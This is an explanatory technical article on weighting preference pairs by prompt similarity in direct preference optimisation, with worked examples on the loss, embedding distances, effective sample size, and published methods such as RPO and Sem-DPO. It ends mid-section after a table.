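# Weighting training examples by prompt similarity in preference optimisation

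## Preference pairs, direct preference optimisation and prompt embeddings

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Someone reads two answers (responses) to the same request (the prompt) and marks the better one. Training then shifts the model, called the policy, towards responses like the one marked. The ordinary version gives every comparison equal weight. In weighting by prompt similarity, the developer measures how close prompts are in meaning and gives some comparisons more weight on that basis.

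### A preference pair and the probability behind it

Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" One response reads, "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water." Another reads, "Eggs are a good source of protein." An annotator picks the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. One of the training sets used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) contains 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred.

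In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a preference dataset as the product of three random draws: a prompt from some pool, two responses from a model, and a label from a distribution of human preferences. If the weight of an ordinary pair depends only on its prompt, the weight changes only the mix of prompts. For example, doubling the weight of every cooking question has the same effect on the total loss as entering every cooking pair twice, and adds no new judgements about cooking.

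The label counts as a random draw because annotators disagree with each other, and the same annotator may judge differently next week. Training therefore needs a probability of preference. Most methods take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, sports results included. Give each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward, which stands for how good the response is. Then

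P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response about eggs changes no prediction about egg answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. Same-prompt comparisons, however many there are, therefore cannot establish whether a good answer about eggs is worth more than a good answer about tax law. This limitation is harmless in ordinary training but starts to matter when someone compares answers to different prompts.

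### The DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy for high reward while keeping it close to the reference model, a frozen copy taken before preference training. The second stage maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

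Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum with one classification loss. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result: for any reward function, the policy that solves the second stage has the form

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π*(y | x) is the probability that the best policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute that sum for a real language model, since the possible responses are far too many. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

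r(x, y) = β × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The first logarithm is the log-ratio of the response. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same x. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. What remains is β times the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio. That difference of log-ratios is the margin, and the DPO loss for one pair, with the policy in training in place of π*, is

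loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.859, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their log-ratios are 0.380 and −0.620. Each equals the reward minus log Z (0.620), so log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in reward, 1.000.

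Suppose a second prompt has two possible responses, both with a reward of 1. The best policy is then the same as the reference policy on that prompt, so both log-ratios are 0, while log Z is 1. The better response to the first prompt has the same reward as either of these responses, but its log-ratio is 0.380 higher. The difference in rewards also includes the term β × [log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)], which cancels when both responses are to the same prompt but not here. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, RPO, that makes comparisons of this kind and has to deal with the leftover term.

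Language models assign tiny probabilities to whole responses, so programs store their logarithms. Suppose the chosen response to the egg question has a log-probability of −12 under the policy and −14 under the reference model, which gives a log-ratio of 2. The rejected response has log-probabilities of −15 and −14, which give a log-ratio of −1. The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, 3. With β at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. The policy and reference model are identical at the start of training, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.693. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair.

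β determines how large a margin the policy needs to reach a given loss. At β = 0.5, the same margin of 3 brings the loss down to 0.201. At β = 0.01, the loss is still 0.678, and the policy would need a margin of 150 to reach 0.201. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model, which can make its output worse. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model with DPO on recordings of real speakers and counted the words that a transcription program got wrong in the model's output. The error rate was 3.87% before any preference training, 4.59% after training at β = 0.1, and 29.78% at β = 0.01. They tried only two values of β on one speech model with one source of recordings, so their results show that a small β can be harmful but don't establish a safe range.

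The loss falls when the margin, the gap between the two log-ratios, widens, and this can happen while both responses become less likely. Their measurements show this in the average log-probability per token. A token is the small unit in which such a model writes. At β = 0.1, DPO lowered this average by 0.348 on the expert recordings, the kind of speech that training had favoured, and by about 1.45 on samples of the model's own earlier output, the kind that training had disfavoured. A larger weight on a pair therefore pushes harder for a wider margin, but does not by itself guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable.

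DPO also weights each pair itself, because its gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, contains the factor σ(−β × margin). This factor is 0.43 for the egg pair and 0.95, at the same β, for a pair that the policy orders wrongly with a margin of −30. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could degenerate. A similarity weight in front of the loss multiplies this factor, so a pair with a high similarity weight may still contribute little once the policy has learned to order it correctly.

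### Turning closeness of meaning into a weight

A prompt embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a neural network called a text encoder produces from a prompt. The encoder's training tends to place texts of similar meaning in similar directions. Embeddings can therefore capture the similarity between "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Minutes needed for a firm yolk", which have no word in common and would be far apart if measured by shared words. Yin and colleagues took their embeddings from small public encoders, chiefly all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

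The usual way to compare two embeddings is by the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so it is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors in opposite directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 and their cosine distance is 0.4.

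A common way to turn a distance d into a weight is exp(−d / τ). The constant τ (tau) is called the temperature, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The weight is divided by about 2.7 each time the distance grows by τ. The table applies the formula to four prompts, using invented distances from the egg question.

| Prompt | Distance | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
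|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes needed for a firm yolk | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| How do I poach salmon? | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |

At the higher temperature, the question about Peru still has a seventh of the full weight. At the lower temperature it has almost none, and even the prompt about salmon has very little. The weight is never exactly zero at a finite distance, so discarding distant prompts entirely requires a separate cut-off.

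The code in Yin and colleagues' appendix computes the distance in the RPO weight as 1 minus the cosine, but the formula in their main text uses the cosine itself. Read literally, the formula would give the closest prompts the smallest weights, the reverse of what they describe, so the code is the better guide for reproducing the weight.

### The effective number of examples

When weights are unequal, a few heavy examples can dominate an average. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of examples, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the column at τ = 0.5, the weights add up to 2.51, which squares to 6.29, and the squared weights add up to 2.07. The effective number is 6.29 / 2.07, or about 3.0, so the four examples are roughly equivalent to three equally weighted ones. At τ = 0.1, the effective number is 2.0.

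Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves the effective number unchanged. It equals the number of examples when the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than all the others combined. The measure comes from the variance of a weighted average. For independent measurements with the same amount of noise, a weighted average of four examples with an effective number of 2 is as noisy as a plain average of two. Training examples rarely meet those conditions exactly. The effective number also depends only on the weights, so it would be the same if the two remaining prompts were about Peru and none were about eggs. It therefore can't be used to tell whether the weighted data still cover what users ask.

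### Similar to what?

The similarity weight exp(−d / τ) depends on the distance d between two prompts. In an ordinary preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so d is 0 and the weight is 1 for every pair. Weighting by the distance within a pair therefore does not change DPO. In practice, "weighting by prompt similarity" has three meanings, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

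Similarity may be measured between the two prompts of a cross-prompt pair, in which the chosen response answers one prompt and the rejected response answers another. A good answer about boiling eggs paired with a poor answer about firm yolks would then get a high weight, while the same good answer paired with a poor answer about Peru would get a low one. The weight reflects how much sense it makes to compare the two responses.

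A developer may instead compare each training prompt with the prompts that the finished model will receive. Someone building a cooking assistant would give more weight to the egg and salmon questions and less to the Peru question, even though all the pairs are sound comparisons. The ideal weight for this purpose is a density ratio, which is how common a kind of prompt is in use divided by how common it is in the training data.

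A developer may also compare each prompt with the rest of the training set. If five hundred of a thousand prompts ask about boiled eggs in slightly different words, they make up half of the average loss, and the developer may want to reduce the weight of each one. Closeness then lowers an example's weight, whereas in a cross-prompt pair or with a target set it raises the weight. The same embeddings and distances can therefore raise or lower the weight of the same egg question, depending on what the developer is trying to correct.

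Some methods weight single tokens. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights preference pairs by how probable the two responses are under the current policy. Neither kind of weight depends on how similar one prompt is to another.

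## What it means for two prompts to be close

Weighting training examples by prompt similarity assumes that prompts with nearby embeddings call for similar judgements of their answers. This assumption can fail for any given pair of prompts because the encoder uses only the prompt's text and has no information about which answers people prefer.

One way to make the assumption exact is to limit how fast the reward can change with distance. For any response y and any two prompts x₁ and x₂,

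|r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂)

where d is the cosine distance and L is a constant. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If L is small, the reward is smooth across prompts. If L is large, the reward is rough, and a small change of prompt can change which answer is better.

Suppose response A leads response B by 1 in reward on the egg question, so that annotators prefer A 73% of the time. Moving to another prompt at distance d can change each reward by up to L × d, and so the lead by up to 2 × L × d. With L = 1, the lead on the firm-yolk question, at a distance of 0.04, must lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and the probability of preferring A between 0.72 and 0.75. On the salmon question, at a distance of 0.40, the lead can range from 0.2 to 1.8, and the probability from 0.55 to 0.86. With L = 10, the firm-yolk question has these same wider ranges.

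Weighting training pairs towards a target set of prompts only requires the preferred response's reward advantage to carry over to those prompts, because each pair still compares two responses to one prompt. A cross-prompt pair compares rewards on two different prompts, so it also requires the general level of reward to be similar on both. Yin and colleagues make a related assumption when they treat the partition function Z(x) as nearly equal for similar prompts. Down-weighting near-duplicate prompts assumes that their preference judgements are mostly the same, and loses information if they differ.

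### Hard cases

Paraphrases are easy to handle because almost any answer that suits one also suits the other, as with "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and "Minutes needed for a firm yolk". Negated requests are much harder. "Suggest a birthday cake with nuts" and "Suggest a birthday cake without nuts" differ by one word, but a good answer to the first could be dangerous for someone who asked the second. An encoder that mainly captures the topic would place them close together. A developer can check for this problem by embedding a few such pairs and measuring the distances before relying on the weights.

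Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took real pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. Using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder that Yin and colleagues used by default, they found seven pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. They then read each pair and decided whether its prompts deserved the same rating.

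| Subject | How the two prompts differ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | Technical wording only | Same |
| Reverse-engineering an app | A security researcher's method, or a penetration-testing student's question | Same |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Common degrees among senior executives, or the chief executive's own college and major | Same |
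| Gaining children's trust online | Under 12, or 14 to 16 | First is higher |
| A story about children tormenting a cat | General cruelty, or injuries and decline over several days | Second is higher |
| Objects people use for self-injury | With or without a stated wish to avoid the risks | Second is higher |
| Pupil records at a named school | How the school handles grades, or which personal details it records | Second is higher |

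A cosine of 0.70 is a distance of 0.30, which gives a weight of exp(−0.30 / 0.5) ≈ 0.55 at τ = 0.5, the temperature that Yin and colleagues chose for paired data. A cross-prompt comparison from any of these seven pairs would therefore receive at least 55% of the weight of a same-prompt comparison, although four of the pairs differ in a way that the researchers thought should change the rating.

The two self-injury prompts share a subject and most of their meaning but differ in apparent intent. Someone who says they want to avoid the risks may need a list of things to lock away, while the same question without that explanation may call for a more careful reply. Intent can also be missing from the text. "How do I open this door without the key?" has the same embedding whether the owner or a burglar types it, unless the encoder also receives the earlier conversation.

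The two Goldman Sachs prompts have the same topic but different tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues treated them as equivalent because both ask for harmless public information. This is reasonable for a harm rating, but a perfect answer about the chief executive's college would be useless to someone asking which degrees are common among senior staff. Whether two prompts are close enough therefore depends on what the annotators are judging, but their cosine similarity is the same whatever is being judged.

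Encoders can also place prompts too far apart. A request to translate a recipe into French shares little subject matter with a request to translate a tax form, but the same standard of accuracy applies to both translations. A weight based on topic would give the comparison between them almost no influence on training.

### Whether people rate close prompts alike

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether the same person gave close prompts similar ratings. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators supplied 673 pairs of ratings, and 240 (36%) were inconsistent.

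Annotators usually gave similar scores to prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. The three pairs of such prompts accounted for 281 of the 673 gaps. Of these, 70.8% were no more than 15 points, 12.5% were between 16 and 30 points, and 16.7% were larger. One annotator scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

If people respond mainly to meaning, the gaps should be larger on the four pairs of prompts that differ in substance. The published breakdown for these pairs can't show whether they are, because it conflicts with the total. Under the paper's definitions, it implies 286 gaps of more than 15 points on the four pairs alone, but the total for all seven pairs is only 240. If that total is correct, the four pairs account for at most 158 of those gaps, or 40% of their 392 ratings. People would then have given similar scores at least 60% of the time to prompts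 that the researchers thought differed in harm.

That would modestly support the smoothness assumption, at least for harm ratings. However, some annotators may have rated both prompts near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for the ratings to differ. Similarity weighting also depends on agreement falling as distance grows, and this can't be tested with seven pairs above a single similarity threshold.

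Their other dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, so this result tells us little about neighbouring prompts. The responses were also identical in only 65 of those, so many of the inconsistencies may reflect different responses.

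The researchers narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model matched. In one of them, a person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A person's scores can therefore differ even when the distance between prompts is zero, and weighting by similarity does not correct this. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the cases do not show how common such differences are.

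Scores like these may exaggerate the problem for preference pairs, because someone in a generous mood may score both responses higher and still prefer the same one. The PluriHarms ratings are even less like preference judgements, because they concern the prompt rather than a response to it.

Combining judgements from many neighbouring prompts would reduce random errors but not systematic ones, and some of the errors in PluriHarms are systematic. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A method that uses judgements from neighbouring prompts could therefore inherit a bias towards underrating harm.

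### Smooth or rough reward

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) study which comparisons are most worth sending to annotators, including comparisons between answers to different prompts. They argue that such comparisons make sense if one reward function covers every prompt and people choose according to it. Changing one word in a prompt without changing its meaning probably doesn't change which responses are helpful, so answers to the two versions should be comparable.

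They also recognise that the reward may be "very rough" across prompts, in which case a reward function learned from one prompt might not help find a better answer to another. They suggest that real prompts may lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, a thin, structured part of the embedding space. If the reward changes gradually along that manifold, comparisons across prompts could help a model learn how the reward changes.

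Both possibilities are plausible, and Shen and colleagues do not measure which one holds. A direct test would take pairs of prompts at many different distances, have people judge the same responses under both prompts, and plot the change in judgement against the distance. The result is likely to vary by subject. Judgements may change gradually over fairly long distances for factual questions about cooking, while a few different words can change them sharply for requests near a safety boundary, as in the self-injury pair.

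The argument also depends heavily on the condition that the meaning stays the same. The two cake requests differ by one word too, but that word reverses what the user wants. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether a judgement carries over, and an embedding is better only if its encoder captures the change.

### Testing the encoder

Yin and colleagues tested three encoders by training LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, with RPO weights from each encoder. They used the Anthropic dialogues and three temperatures. GPT-4 then compared 256 of each model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of the model's responses that GPT-4 judged better.

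| Encoder | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 66.80 | 68.75 | 67.97 |
| sentence-t5-large | 67.38 | 65.23 | 65.43 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 67.58 | 67.78 | 65.43 |

The best and worst results, 68.75% and 65.23%, differ by only 9 comparisons out of 256. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 3.5 points between the highest and lowest of nine results. The averages for the three encoders are even closer, at 67.8%, 66.0% and 66.9%, so the test doesn't show that any encoder is better than another.

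Yin and colleagues list RPO's dependence on the encoder as a limitation and warn that a weak encoder may miss similarities between prompts. That may be true, but these results do not show it. The encoder with the highest average is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which they describe as efficient, and the one with the lowest is sentence-t5-large, which they chose for its semantically rich embeddings.

The experiment also did little to test the encoders on hard cases. RPO compares only prompts that are on the same GPU at the same time, so a batch of 64 spread over eight GPUs gives groups of eight. Eight prompts drawn at random from 170,000 dialogues will rarely include both a request and its negation. An encoder that confuses the two could therefore score well here but still cause problems in a dataset with many similar prompts, or in a method that searches for each prompt's closest match.

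### Adding the response to the embedding

A developer can also embed the prompt and response together. This could help separate prompts that share a topic but set different tasks, because a poem about photosynthesis looks quite unlike an explanation of it. But the weight then depends on the responses as well as the prompts. The distance between the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt is no longer zero, so same-prompt pairs receive unequal weights, with the highest going to pairs whose two responses are most alike. Polite refusals of unrelated requests may also end up close together because they use similar wording.

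Yin and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the language model Mistral-7B on the Anthropic dialogues and testing it on held-out dialogues and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions.

| Text in the embedding | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 78.52 | 38.88 |
| Prompt and response | 80.86 | 35.47 |

Adding the response to the embedding raised the win rate on the dialogues by 2.34 percentage points, or 6 of 256 comparisons, and lowered it on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.41 points, or about 27 of 805 instructions. Yin and colleagues concluded that the combined embedding may help on a particular dataset but generalise less well, and kept the prompt-only version. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the gain on the dialogues is too small to distinguish from chance and the loss on AlpacaEval is not much clearer, so they don't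 settle which embedding is better.

### Sem-DPO and the distance between a prompt and its rewrite

Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, also apply an exponential weight based on cosine distance to DPO, but they measure the distance between different texts. Their language model rewrites short requests for an image generator. For example, it might turn "Realistic robotic spider poster" into a longer prompt with extra artistic detail. In each preference pair, the prompt x is the user's request, and the two responses are a preferred rewrite y_w and a rejected one. The weight is

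W(x, y_w) = exp(−α × d(x, y_w))

where d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the request and the preferred rewrite. The constant α does the job of 1/τ, so their main setting of α = 8 corresponds to a temperature of 0.125. W is an outside weight, meaning that it multiplies the DPO loss for that pair. A preferred rewrite at a distance of 0.1 from the request gets a weight of 0.45, and one at 0.3 gets a weight of 0.09. The rejected rewrite has no effect on the weight.

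The aim is to stop the model from learning rewrites that produce attractive images of the wrong thing. Mohamed and colleagues started with 50,000 requests, generated candidate rewrites and turned them into images with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used an automatic scorer, ImageReward, to produce the preference labels. They trained two small language models, Qwen-1.5B and GPT-2, and tested each on 200 prompts from each of three datasets.

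Sem-DPO beat plain DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. In the detailed results, its CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a text, was 2% to 10% higher, less than the 8% to 12% given in the abstract. Its PickScore, which predicts which image people would prefer, was 0.4% to 4% higher. With GPT-2, however, the users' original requests had higher CLIP scores than the Sem-DPO rewrites on two of the three datasets. The conference version, also titled *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), adds a third language model and comparisons with several other variants of DPO.

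The results depended on the strength of the weighting, α. At α = 1 or 2, they were close to those of plain DPO. The CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with α = 4 and fell to about 0.266 with α = 15. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the decline to weights becoming so small that useful examples are lost. The effective number of examples measures this loss.

These results show that distances from a ready-made encoder can improve preference training when staying close to the prompt is part of the task. They provide no evidence about distances between training prompts, because the weight does not use those distances. The same weight would also not suit ordinary questions, where a good answer may need to be very different from the question. For example, if a user asks how long to boil an egg, "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water" is a better answer than a restatement of the question, even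 though the restatement would be closer to the prompt.

The paper also claims a mathematical limit on how far the result can drift from the request. It assumes that the image generator is accurate enough to place the image of any prompt y within a distance ε of y's own embedding. The triangle inequality then gives

distance(request, image) ≤ distance(request, rewrite) + ε

This is correct under the assumption, but it does not show how large the distance between the request and the rewrite will be after training. The inequality applies equally to a model trained with plain DPO or one with no preference training. It therefore does not support the abstract's claim that Sem-DPO keeps rewrites within a provably bounded neighbourhood of the original request.

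## When weighting examples changes the learned policy

Changing the strength of Sem-DPO's weights changed its results, but when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a weight that depends only on the prompt can leave the best policy unchanged. Whether such a weight matters in practice depends mainly on how much of the model different prompts share and how long training lasts.

### The invariance result

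Kim and colleagues write the DPO loss in a form that allows for disagreement between annotators. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2, and let m be the margin of response 1 over response 2. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

loss = −p × log σ(βm) − (1 − p) × log σ(−βm)

Its slope with respect to m is −β × [p − σ(βm)], which is zero where σ(βm) = p. At that point, the policy's predicted preference equals the annotators' actual preference. Solving for the margin gives

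m = logit(p) / β

where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)] is the inverse of the sigmoid. If annotators prefer a long answer to a short one 75% of the time, logit(p) is 1.10, and the best margin at β = 0.1 is 11.0.

When each prompt x has a positive outside weight w(x), the total loss is the sum over prompts of w(x) times the prompt's frequency times its average loss. If the policy can take any probabilities on one prompt without affecting its probabilities on the others, each term can be minimised separately. Multiplying a term by a positive weight does not change which probabilities minimise it, so the best policy is the same for every choice of positive weights.

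A weight of zero removes the prompt from the total loss, so the policy on that prompt no longer affects the loss and the data no longer determine how the model should answer it. If the prompt had its own parameters, training would leave the policy on it equal to the reference model. A very small positive weight has the same optimum as a large one, but training may take so long to reach it that the result in practice resembles that of a zero weight.

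### Weights that depend on the responses

The invariance result covers weights that depend only on the prompt, not on the responses or the label. If the weights also vary with the responses, the optimum still does not change as long as the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the policy is flexible enough to match the preference probability of every pair at once.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of three rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the policy can only approximate the preferences, and giving more weight to the comparison of A with B shifts the policy towards A. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses the optimum without assuming Bradley-Terry and finds that DPO adds probability to responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Weighting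 a prompt's pairs unequally changes the distributions of both chosen and rejected responses, so it can change the policy.

A weight that depends on which response won has a stronger effect, because it changes the apparent preference itself. If the weight is w₁ when response 1 wins and w₂ when response 2 wins, the fitted probability becomes

p × w₁ / [p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂]

Sem-DPO uses a weight of this kind. Suppose one rewrite wins 75% of the time but has a weight of 0.09 because it lies further from the request, while the other has a weight of 0.45. The fitted probability for the first rewrite is then about 0.38, so even a fully flexible policy would learn to favour the rewrite that most annotators rejected. The developer may intend this, but the weighting changes the goal of training as well as the emphasis on different examples.

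### Two prompts with one margin

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it cannot always adjust its answers to one prompt separately. In the extreme case, two prompts share a single margin between a long answer and a short one. On prompt A, annotators prefer the long answer with probability 0.75. On prompt B, they prefer it with probability 0.40. Setting the slope of the weighted loss to zero gives

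σ(βm) = (w_A × 0.75 + w_B × 0.40) / (w_A + w_B)

The fitted probability is therefore the weighted average of the two preferences.

| Weight on A : weight on B | Fitted probability for the long answer | Margin at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.575 | 3.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.6625 | 6.7 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.4875 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, the policy favours the long answer on both prompts, although 60% of annotators prefer the short answer on B. When B has three times the weight of A, the policy favours the short answer on both, although 75% of annotators prefer the long answer on A. The switch occurs at 2.5 times the weight. No weighting is right for both prompts, because that would require a margin of 11.0 on A and −4.1 on B, and the weights only determine which prompt has the larger error.

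*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains a similar reversal, with three responses to one prompt. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore lowers that of the second. The dataset has 50 comparisons of the first response with the third, but only 5 of each other pair. This has the same effect as giving the comparison of the first and third responses ten times the weight of each of the others.

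Annotators usually prefer the first response to the third, and raising θ is the only way to widen the gap between them. DPO therefore raises θ to 0.40, which changes the probabilities to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward. AuxDPO, the paper's own method, keeps the correct order even with the unequal counts. A real language model has far more than one adjustable number, so the example shows that DPO can cause such reversals but not how often it does.

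Sharing a margin is harmless when annotators have the same preference on both prompts. If they prefer the long answer with probability 0.60 on both A and B, every weighting leads to 0.60, given unlimited labels. With a limited number, the weights still change the result. Suppose each prompt has ten labels, of which seven favour the long answer on A and five on B. The fitted probability is 0.60 with equal weights, 0.65 at 3:1 and 0.55 at 1:3, and these differences come entirely from chance. Unequal weights also make chance errors larger on average, because they reduce the effective number of examples, from 20 to 16 at 3:1.

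When nearby prompts share their preferences, the main drawback of weighting is that it makes the estimate noisier. It cannot improve the optimum, which was already correct. Weighting can help only when preferences differ between prompts and the developer cares more about some prompts than others, or when some labels are more reliable than others.

### Outside and inside weights

An inside weight multiplies the margin before the sigmoid. For a pair with a clear winner, the two kinds of weighted loss are

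outside: −w × log σ(β × margin)

inside: −log σ(w × β × margin)

An inside weight is equivalent to using a different β for that pair, namely w × β. To find its effect on the best margin, repeat the earlier calculation with wβ in place of β. The slope is zero where σ(wβm) = p, so

m = logit(p) / (wβ)

The outside weight cancels when we set the slope to zero, so the best margin is still logit(p) / β. The table gives the best margin for p = 0.75 and β = 0.1.

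| Weight | Outside | Inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 43.9 |

Halving a weight inside the sigmoid therefore doubles the best margin. If a developer lowers such a weight to limit the influence of a doubtful comparison, the change instead lets that comparison move the policy further from the reference model. The invariance result does not apply to weights inside the sigmoid, even when every prompt has its own parameters. This matters for published methods because RPO places its similarity weights inside the sigmoid, whereas Diffusion-RPO, a related method for image generators, places them outside.

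The force on the margin m is w × β × σ(−βm) with an outside weight and w × β × σ(−wβm) with an inside weight. At the start of training the margin is 0 and both formulas give wβ / 2, so halving either kind of weight halves the first step. When the margin reaches 20, with β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the force is 0.0060 with the outside weight and 0.0134 with the inside weight, because the inside weight slows the decline in force that normally occurs as the policy learns a pair. The two kinds of weight may therefore show little difference in a short training run but can give quite different policies after a long one.

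### When the model can fit every label

So far, p has been strictly between 0 and 1. Many preference datasets have only one label for each pair, so the observed preference is always 1 for the chosen response. Since logit(1) is infinite, no finite margin minimises the loss, and increasing the margin always lowers it for any positive β. A model flexible enough to order every training pair correctly can therefore keep widening all its margins without any compromise between prompts.

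Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weights on ordinary classifiers in this situation. They trained a network to separate 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data that share had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models, each represented by a majority vote of nine runs, agreed on the label of a test image. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average was 78%.

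The effect was similar on text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model that does not generate text, to decide whether two sentences had the same meaning. With extreme weights, the share of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so a normal run would end while the weights still had a large effect.

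Their other tests help identify the cause. Flipping 5% of the labels in each class made little difference, because the network could still fit the wrong labels. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weighting the loss did not correct the resulting imbalance. Discarding an example therefore differs from giving it even a tiny weight, which still lets the network fit it.

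In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved part of this for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training converges to the same boundary for any positive weights that stay within fixed limits. As the parameters grow, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the loss. An example's contribution shrinks exponentially as its margin widens, so a modest further increase in the margin can offset any fixed weight. The weights affect only how fast training converges, and giving more weight to examples close to the boundary can speed it up. If the classes overlap, the weights help to determine the final boundary.

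Part of the argument carries over to DPO, which uses the same type of loss. But changing a DPO margin changes the policy's probabilities, whereas a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. The calculation below assumes one pair with its own parameters, a label that always favours the same response, very small training steps and β = 0.1. Training lasts 1,000 times as long in the late column as in the early column.

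| Weight | Early margin | Late margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 69 |
| 3, outside | 10.7 | 80 |
| 0.5, outside | 2.4 | 62 |
| 0.5, inside | 2.4 | 110 |

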